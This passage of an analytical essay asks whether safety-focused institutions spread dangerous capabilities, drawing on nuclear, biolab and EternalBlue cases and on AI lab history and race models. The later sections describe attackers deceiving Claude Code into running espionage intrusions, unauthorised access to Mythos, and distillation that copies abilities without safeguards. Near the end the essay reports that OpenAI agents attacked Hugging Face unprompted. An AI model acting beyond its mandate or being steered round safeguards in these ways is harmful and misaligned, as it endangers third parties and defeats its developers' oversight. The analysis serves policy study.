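An energy programme seems to more than double the risk on the broader definition. But 0.51% amounts to only four weapons programmes in 780 country-years (one country observed for one year), so a single doubtful case matters a great deal. Iran is doubtful because work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build anyway. When Miller allowed for this, the odds were still 40% higher with an energy programme, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. An industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledges that any effect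 is hard to detect when events are so rare. His figures give little support to a large effect, but they can't exclude a modest one.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because Fuhrmann's agreements include training and research reactors, which Miller leaves out. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power station. France, one of Summerscales's examples, began its first power reactor only after its weapons programme, so it is a poor example of an energy programme leading to a bomb. France might still have benefited from other kinds of help.

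Miller explains his result by arguing that a nuclear power industry makes a country easier to watch and punish. Foreign suppliers and inspectors see what it is doing. Thirty-one countries run nuclear power programmes, but only twelve make fuel for the most common type of reactor, so a government that starts a weapons programme risks losing electricity. These restraints exist largely because officials had worried since the 1940s that reactors would spread the bomb.

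A supplier can cut off hosted access to an AI model, as it can reactor fuel, but it cannot take back open weights, much as it cannot take back what a scientist has learned in training. On this reading, Atoms for Peace supports the critics' second premise, that the technology reaches others, mainly for help that cannot be withdrawn. It has no bearing on their first premise, because the bomb already existed.

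Atoms for Peace also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. The agency partly tests the 1946 consultants' claim that inspectors have to build, because it inspects nuclear sites but owns no mines and makes no bombs. Its record is mixed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely undetected, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme. In 1992, however, the agency's analysis showed that North Korea had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors therefore don't have to build weapons, but the agency's inspectors learn part of their work from people who do. Summerscales reports that they all train at Los Alamos, on instruments that the laboratory often developed itself.

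### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had spent much of his career working on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

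The genetic part of that evidence came from scientists working for the FBI, who found a few rare variants in the anthrax from the letters and searched for them in more than a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain. The matches pointed to a flask in Ivins's care. The FBI then asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the work. Their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his hours in the laboratory.

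The committee did agree that the letters contained the Ames strain, which was known mainly from laboratory collections. So even if the FBI had the wrong man, the anthrax probably came from a research laboratory. This supports the critics' second premise. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the institution had trained and trusted, and no foreign spy or burglar was needed.

The case gives little support to the other premises. Anthrax occurs in nature, so the laboratory did not invent it, and it is hard to develop a vaccine without testing it against the disease. The critics have a better argument about what happened next. The attacks prompted a large increase in American biodefence spending, and many more laboratories and people gained access to dangerous organisms. If an insider was to blame, this response increased the number of people with similar access. In 2009 the Government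 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that no agency was responsible for assessing the combined risk from the growing number of high-security laboratories.

An AI laboratory has the same problem with trusted staff, but a theft could do more damage. Someone who steals an anthrax sample needs skill to grow more, whereas a stolen model file already contains much of the model's capability.

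### The leak at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease rarely harms people, but it spreads so quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs that governments slaughter whole herds to stop it. An epidemic in 2001 led Britain to kill more than six million animals and cost the country about £8 billion. The Institute for Animal Health at Pirbright, in Surrey, was the national centre for diagnosing and studying it. In August 2007 the disease broke out again on a farm a few miles from the institute.

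The virus was a strain from the 1960s that no longer circulated among animals but was in use at the Pirbright site. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought that live virus had most likely leaked from old drains and that construction lorries had carried contaminated soil off the site. They could not establish who had released it. Merial, a private vaccine manufacturer, shared the site and the drains with the institute and grew far more of the virus than the institute did.

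The Pirbright site, which worked to control foot-and-mouth disease, accidentally released the virus. The accident didn't teach anyone how to do anything new, so the critics' first two premises are of little use here.

The third premise compares harm with protection, and on that comparison the Pirbright case may even favour the institute. The outbreak reached eight farms and cost the government and the livestock industry roughly £150 million, according to Iain Anderson's official review of 2008. That is about 2% of the cost of the 2001 epidemic. If the institute's work reduces the cost of one epidemic of that size by even a few per cent, it saves more than the leak cost. This is an argument for having the institute, but it does not excuse the faulty drains, which Britain could have repaired without losing any protection.

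The problem was partly that the government's farming department both licensed the site and paid for much of the institute's work. A later review recommended that the Health and Safety Executive regulate such laboratories instead, and the government made the change. AI companies have less outside supervision than Pirbright had, and their accidents may be harder to trace. Investigators could compare the virus on the farm with the strains at the site, but after a cyberattack they may not be able to tell which model helped to write it.

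### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign computer networks and also helps to protect American ones. These jobs conflict whenever the agency finds a flaw in software that both Americans and its targets use. If it tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer can fix the flaw, which protects Americans but closes a way into the targets' networks. If it keeps the flaw secret, Americans and the targets both remain exposed. The US government uses a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose such flaws.

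EternalBlue was the NSA's name for an exploit that used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows operating system. Former officials told the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They said it produced a remarkable amount of intelligence, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The agency kept it until it had reason to think that someone had stolen it. The rest happened quickly:

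| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announces that it has NSA hacking tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, releases a patch |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, spreads around the world with EternalBlue's help |
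| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive program that also uses EternalBlue, spreads from Ukraine |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office, and the health department later estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million. NotPetya was worse, with worldwide damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

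EternalBlue is the critics' best case of these. The NSA, which had a duty to protect networks, built a tool for breaking into them, lost it, and saw two hostile governments use it against the public. The case also supports the critics' fourth premise, at least for part of the agency's work. To protect Windows users, the NSA had to find and report the flaw. Keeping a working exploit secret for five years was necessary only for spying.

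However, the NSA's decision can't fairly be blamed for all $10 billion of the damage. NotPetya could also spread using stolen passwords, so it would have done some damage without EternalBlue. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck and 105 days before NotPetya did, but many victims had not installed it. The intelligence the agency gathered over those five years may also have prevented serious harm, but the public can't check this. The critics can show that the tool spread and did a great deal of damage, but not that the damage outweighed the benefit.

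A stolen AI model that can find software flaws is a worse problem than a stolen exploit like EternalBlue, because the model will keep finding new flaws, whereas the exploit is useless against anyone who has installed the patch. Anthropic's partners can report every flaw that Mythos Preview discovers, as critics of the NSA wanted the agency to do, but reporting them won't make the model any less dangerous.

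### How often others find the same flaw

The NSA's case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. Secrecy does the public little harm while only the agency knows of the flaw, but it leaves people exposed if the secret leaks or if criminals or foreign spies are likely to find the flaw themselves. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often others find the same flaw and reached very different answers.

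In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 software flaws for which a private group had written exploits between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. They found no feature that reliably predicted how long a flaw would stay secret, which makes it hard for an agency to keep only those that others are unlikely to find.

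In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris analyzed more than 4,300 flaws reported in browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently by at least two people within a year. They suggested that flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days that investigators detect each year.

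The second estimate is probably too high for more obscure software, because companies often pay people to report flaws in popular browsers and phones, so many researchers search the same code and find the same flaws. RAND counted a rediscovery only when somebody made it public, so its estimate leaves out flaws that a foreign agency also found and kept secret. Neither study could directly observe these secret rediscoveries, which matter most to the NSA.

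The difference becomes large over time. Suppose the yearly chance of rediscovery stays constant and the agency keeps a flaw for five years, as it reportedly did with EternalBlue. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw in that time is about 25%. At 15% a year it is 56%, and at 20% it is 67%. An agency could reasonably risk keeping a valuable flaw at RAND's rate, but at the higher rates somebody else is more likely than not to find it.

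A high rate of rediscovery strengthens the critics' case against secrecy, because other people are probably finding the same flaws. But it weakens their claim that the institution's discovery put the flaw in dangerous hands, since somebody else would soon have found it anyway.

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. If several companies' models now search the same popular code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and sooner than people did. RAND's 5.7% would then understate how quickly secret flaws are discovered today.

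## Whether someone else would have built it anyway

Researchers can estimate how often two people find the same software flaw because there are thousands of flaws to count. Powerful AI has only one history, and the safety-oriented laboratories are part of it, so nobody can make a similar estimate. The evidence on premise 1 is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from the laboratories themselves.

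### The inevitability defence

The fullest early version of the laboratories' defence is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It starts from the forecast that rapid progress would continue. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and research on "scaling laws" had found that models improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more data. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it anticipated.

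Anthropic argued that if dangerous models are coming, somebody has to learn how to make them safe, and that this work needs models that are among the most capable in existence. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how a method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models can prove it. Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because some of the research involves retraining a model or inspecting its internal workings.

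Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and said it had to make every effort to prevent this. It said it mostly did not publish its capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It cited the first version of Claude as evidence of restraint. Anthropic trained the model in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

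That episode is the closest thing to an experiment on premise 1. Anthropic held back a chatbot, and within the year OpenAI released one, launching ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. But Willison cites a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT. Anthropic's restraint alone delayed a chatbot's release by a few months, and nobody knows how much longer the delay would have been if OpenAI had held back too.

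A more awkward problem with the forecast is that people worried about AI helped to discover the scaling laws, showed that they worked, and later cited them as a reason to expect rapid progress. According to the same 2023 essay, several of Anthropic's founders worked out the laws at OpenAI in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, partly because of those results. They also had a safety motive, since a model that could read and write would be easier to use in experiments on human values. Others might have found the laws soon afterwards, because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar regularities in 2017. It is less clear who else would have bet so much money on them by 2020.

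The researcher Andy Matuschak, in the note *Anthropic*, complained that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of whom gain from going faster, or how the company's actions would affect other laboratories. Leaving out the effect on other laboratories matters more here, because premise 1 is mostly about that effect.

Critics say Anthropic then abandoned its caution. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, its leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. From Claude 3 Opus in 2024 onwards, it released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Anthropic didn't promise to stay second in the 2023 essay. It said only that it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which didn't rule out releasing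 frontier models. But its account of the first Claude implied a rule of waiting until others had nearly caught up, and the later releases don't fit that rule. By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race. Claude Mythos Preview is a mixed case because Anthropic withheld the model but publicised what it could do. According to Schneier, the publicity was enough to set open-source developers to work.

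In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top", in which they copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that this works best when the company is ahead, but now admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Overall, he judges that Anthropic can make the risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

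This is a different defence from the one Anthropic made in 2023. A laboratory could in principle do safety research on a frontier model without selling it or telling anyone about it, but it couldn't influence its rivals that way. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence its rivals, though less powerfully. The blogger Zvi responds to this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He says Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could do the useful part from second or joint first place.

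### DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

The critics' main historical evidence is how these companies came to exist. Alexander's essay covers the first three, and a fourth has since followed.

| Laboratory | Founded | Safety motive | Link to an earlier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Its co-founder Shane Legg had written a thesis on superintelligent machines and thought them a grave danger | None |
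| OpenAI | 2015 | To develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit | Its founders did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to get there first |
| Anthropic | 2021 | To build frontier models with safety research at the centre | Its founders came from OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | To build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing before then | Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist |

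In May 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Later founders could make the same argument about OpenAI, and future founders can make it too. Because the argument justifies every new laboratory equally well, it can't help anyone decide when there are enough.

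Altman has traced the sequence back further, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s. In a tweet of 3 February 2023, reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took it seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

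The part about DeepMind is accurate. Its founders met Peter Thiel, who became an important early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran in 2010. On OpenAI, Altman knows first-hand what motivated him, but he isn't neutral. Yudkowsky was by then a harsh critic, and it suited Altman to point out that his critic had helped. It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else", since other people invented the methods and paid for the chips. But the critics' argument requires only that someone who wanted the danger taken seriously helped two of the main developers get started.

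Like Alexander's shorter history, the sequence shows that fear of AI led people to found new laboratories, which joined the earlier ones instead of replacing them. It is much weaker evidence about whether those laboratories changed when the technology arrived. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic would probably have gone on building models at OpenAI, so at first the split added a competitor but no researchers. That may have sped up development through rivalry and extra investment, or slowed it for a while by dividing a strong team. Developers with no safety mission were also making progress, so anyone who looks only at the laboratories founded out of worry will overestimate how much AI progress depended on them. For example, Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

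Alexander's point that it matters who gets there first applies here too, since without DeepMind and OpenAI the leader might have been a trading firm with no interest in safety. But his point concerns how carefully somebody builds the technology, and accepting it means conceding that the date might have been different.

The laboratories have also believed they could hold others back. Willison quotes an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, later an exhibit in the Musk case, in which Altman discusses discouraging others from releasing similarly powerful models and making it harder for new efforts to get funded. If that was the plan, it did not work. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

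### A model of the race

An extra developer can do harm even if it doesn't change when the technology is built. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how, using a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The most capable team usually wins when *μ* is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when *μ* is small. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

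A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s*, and then one team lowers its own *s* by a tiny amount *ε*.

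- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Once there are enough teams for any of them to cut corners, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

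The teams may also know their own capability, or everyone's. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to two invented settings.

| Setting | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivalry, skill matters less (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Bitter rivalry, skill matters less | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
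| Milder rivalry, skill matters more (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 5) | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Milder rivalry, skill matters more | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in the milder setting, where each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to 1%. A team that knows it is strong expects to win even if it is careful, so only weak teams skimp on safety. Five teams are unlikely to all be weak, so a weak one seldom wins.

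More information mostly increases the danger. When all teams have full information, the leader's level of precaution depends on how far ahead it is. A leader with a small lead has to drop its precautions to stay in front, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues note that full information can still be safer than private information when both skill and enmity matter little. They also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to reach any agreement.

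These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes a single race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Precautions always slow a team down, and all the teams have the same enmity towards one another. Real laboratories release a series of AI systems, the lead passes from one laboratory to another, and customers will sometimes pay for a safer product. The model also doesn't include a date at which AI arrives, so we can't use it to work out whether an extra team brings that date forward.

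The model also makes no allowance for a careful developer. It assumes that all teams fear a disaster equally but cut corners because they are in a race. Anthropic's whole defence is that it would behave differently, and if that is true, its joining the race is less dangerous than the model implies. But sincere worry can also increase the danger. A founder who thinks it would be a calamity for Google to win has high enmity in the model's terms, which drives teams to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but safety-minded laboratories have mostly grown in number instead.

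### An example with dates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a careful developer reaches a dangerous capability at month 0 and gives it only to defenders. Attackers get it at month 5. Without this developer, a less careful one would have released the same capability to everyone, including attackers, at month 3 in one scenario and month 12 in the other. Attackers do 10 units of harm a month once they have it, and the defenders' five-month head start prevents 30 units.

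| When the less careful developer would have released it | Effect on the attackers' date | Harm from the change of date | Harm the head start prevents | Total effect of the careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 2 months later | 20 units less | 30 units | 50 units less harm |
| Month 12 | 7 months earlier | 70 units more | 30 units | 40 units more harm |

The careful developer does the same thing in both rows, but it prevents harm in one and causes harm in the other because of what a rival would have done otherwise. If we count only timing, the developer goes from preventing harm to causing it once the rival's date is later than month 5. The head start moves that point to month 8 because it makes up for three months of earlier attacks.

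The developer has to decide without knowing the rival's date. If the two dates are equally likely, building prevents 5 units of harm on average, which is close to nothing. Building breaks even when the chance of the early date is about 44%. A developer should therefore build if it is nearly certain of an early rival and hold off if it thinks one very unlikely. Many honest estimates will fall in the middle, where a small change of opinion reverses the answer.

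The first row also assumes that the careful developer somehow gets its less careful rival to hold back, since otherwise attackers would not have to wait until month 5. If the rival will release at month 3 regardless, attackers get the capability then, and the careful developer can only give defenders three months to prepare. The argument that someone else would have built it anyway therefore also depends on the careful developer's influence over its rivals, which is why Amodei's race to the top matters so much to it.

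Amodei's evidence for that influence is partly anecdotal. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. A better example is from September 2026, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Still, letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back a finished product for two months.

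In the second row, the attackers' date moves from month 12 to month 5 because the careful developer's work leaks or its example spurs others on. Measured lags between a first model and its imitators can help us estimate the month 5 date, but not whether the date would have been month 3 or month 12 without the careful developer.

### The 2026 calls to slow down together

In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and within six months he had signed a letter about slowing it down.

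Employees of the leading AI companies published the letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in July. They warned that companies close to automating AI research might soon produce systems faster than anyone could understand or control them. Each company and country, they wrote, is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They said the world lacks the tools to set a deliberate pace, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a pause. Willison reports 1,324 signatures and lists Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. By signing, leading figures from three of the four laboratories in the founding sequence blamed a competition that their companies had helped to create.

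OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the laboratories would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. A laboratory in this position can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little, and Anthropic, which had weakened its pledge to pause that February, says more or less that. But Ellen's point about individual researchers applies to companies too, since "somebody else" here means the other laboratories making the same excuse. If the leading developers can slow down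 together, the outcome they call inevitable is partly their own choice.

Amodei (2026) took this further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Giving evaluators this access makes the agreement between companies more credible, since each company has less reason to fear that its rivals are cheating.

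Amodei also explained why he had rejected earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so there was little to do with the extra time. His reason was that a pause would have been of little use, not that it was impossible. He now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Two months later, in his second essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims support premise 1's opponents in different ways. If a pause is infeasible, the technology will arrive anyway, but if it is feasible and only undesirable, the technology arrives because people want it to, and the company that builds it can't disclaim responsibility for when it arrives.

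Karpf denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation can change where that is. But he doesn't trust Amodei, whose company is ahead and preparing to go public, to decide how fast the industry should go. The lead sponsors of three American state AI safety laws put more faith in the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to coordinate among themselves, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

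Coordinating a slowdown is difficult. Agreements between competitors to slow down can be illegal, and Amodei says that some of the most useful kinds would need government support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Outlook India reports that Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies might instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would delay the spread of those capabilities through sales, but the most dangerous models would still exist and could be stolen.

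Governments can at least delay releases. According to Fortune (2026), the shutdown of Fable 5 lasted several weeks, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The pressure on both companies came from a single government, though, and neither had to stop training.

The usual objection to a pause is that China will not join it. Amodei takes this seriously. He still wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely. In a passage Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American lead.

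Even if the objection is right, it only limits how long American companies can slow down. With a one-year lead, they could together take up to a year longer to develop a dangerous capability without a Chinese laboratory reaching it first, assuming Chinese progress continued at the same speed.

Chinese progress might also slow, however, if American laboratories slowed down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, in addition to the chip controls he had already proposed in January. He must therefore think that Chinese laboratories gain something from American chips and American models. The more they gain from the models, the more an American slowdown would slow them too, and the less sense it makes for American laboratories to treat China's progress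 as a fixed deadline.

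## How a capability leaves the institution that built it

Amodei concedes a good part of premise 2, that what an institution builds reaches others, when he asks for protection against model theft and distillation. Anthropic itself has published much of the evidence that this happens. A capability can get out in several ways, which differ in how much they pass on and whether the developer can stop them. Opening an account is the easiest way to use a laboratory's model, though theft gets most of the attention.

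### Misuse of the developer's own product

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' networks. It described the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The intruders had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They aimed it at about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over about ten days it traced the operation, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

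Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic. Its account is more credible because it admits that the company's safeguards failed, but the claim that Claude ran a spying operation almost by itself also makes the product look capable. Independent security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check the story or look for the same intruders.

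Even by Anthropic's account, Claude gave the spies labour more than new skills. They relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can get, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. A state's hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude, though probably fewer of them at once. Unlike the NSA, which had no way to disable EternalBlue, Anthropic could end the group's use of Claude by closing its accounts, though this could not recover what the spies had already stolen.

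Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving suspected state groups, criminals and sellers of spyware. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two military cases. A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo system. Another user, apparently a Chinese military researcher, used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point, the default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so both users had already got around a restriction on who may have it.

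All the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's ordinary models, not Fable or Mythos, except for one case of distillation. This is some evidence that restricting the most dangerous models works, but it is limited because Fable had been on sale only since June, with a gap of several weeks, and because Anthropic can only report the misuse it notices.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises an April 2026 Bloomberg report, members of a private Discord group were using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through the access of one member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic.

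Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems. The rest of the account depends on Bloomberg's reporting. The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, though people who have got into a restricted system have an obvious reason to say that. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

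If the report is right, someone Anthropic had trusted let others in, so they didn't need to get past its best defences. This is a milder version of what the FBI concluded about the anthrax letters. The risk grows with the number of trusted people. If each organisation with access had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so within a year would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200, roughly the number in Project Glasswing after June. The 1% is invented, but anyone planning a controlled release to hundreds of organisations has to assume that an outsider will eventually get in.

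In June 2026 Semafor reported that a group linked to China had also gained access to Mythos. This is a press report, not an established fact. If it is true, it matters much more than the Discord case, because such a group would have reason to use the model for attacks and to keep its access secret.

Both cases concern who could use a hosted model, and Anthropic can cut off that access. Losing the weights would be worse, as happened to Meta in 2023 when someone leaked its LLaMA model after the company shared it with researchers.

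In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, and the order applied much the same logic to an AI model's customers. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. The models later came back, but in the meantime defenders had lost access along with everyone else. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove abilities that other developers have already copied into their own models.

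### How distillation passes on ability without safeguards

Someone copying a stronger model starts with their own model, which has already learned language and programming from large amounts of text. They give the stronger model many tasks, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, describes this as an efficient way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with very little loss of performance. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that doing it to someone else's model without permission bypasses the precautions against theft of the weights.

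The student doesn't automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, staff who watch for abuse and the power to close an account all stay with the original developer. The teacher has also been trained to behave safely, for example by refusing to help with an attack, but the student learns this only if its training examples include enough refusals, and a copier who wants a useful model has little reason to include them. The student's developer may add its own safeguards, but the original developer has no control over whether it does.

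Filters on dangerous requests don't prevent this, because dangerous skills can develop from harmless ones, as they did in Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise argues that a model trained to copy many of another model's harmless answers about code and defence may acquire skills that also work for attack.

How much ability a model gains by learning from another model depends on what it is trained on. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on answers from ChatGPT. Human judges rated the small models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. They closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

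DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got a very different result in January 2025 using examples that included a teacher model's step-by-step reasoning. It trained an existing mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, and this student model correctly answered 72.6% of the questions in an American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same mid-sized model by trial and error, without a teacher, it got 47.0%. Both sides in a dispute about copying would accept that the student had an advantage here, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and reported the result itself. The result concerns mathematics, though, and hacking may be harder to copy.

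### The distillation campaigns

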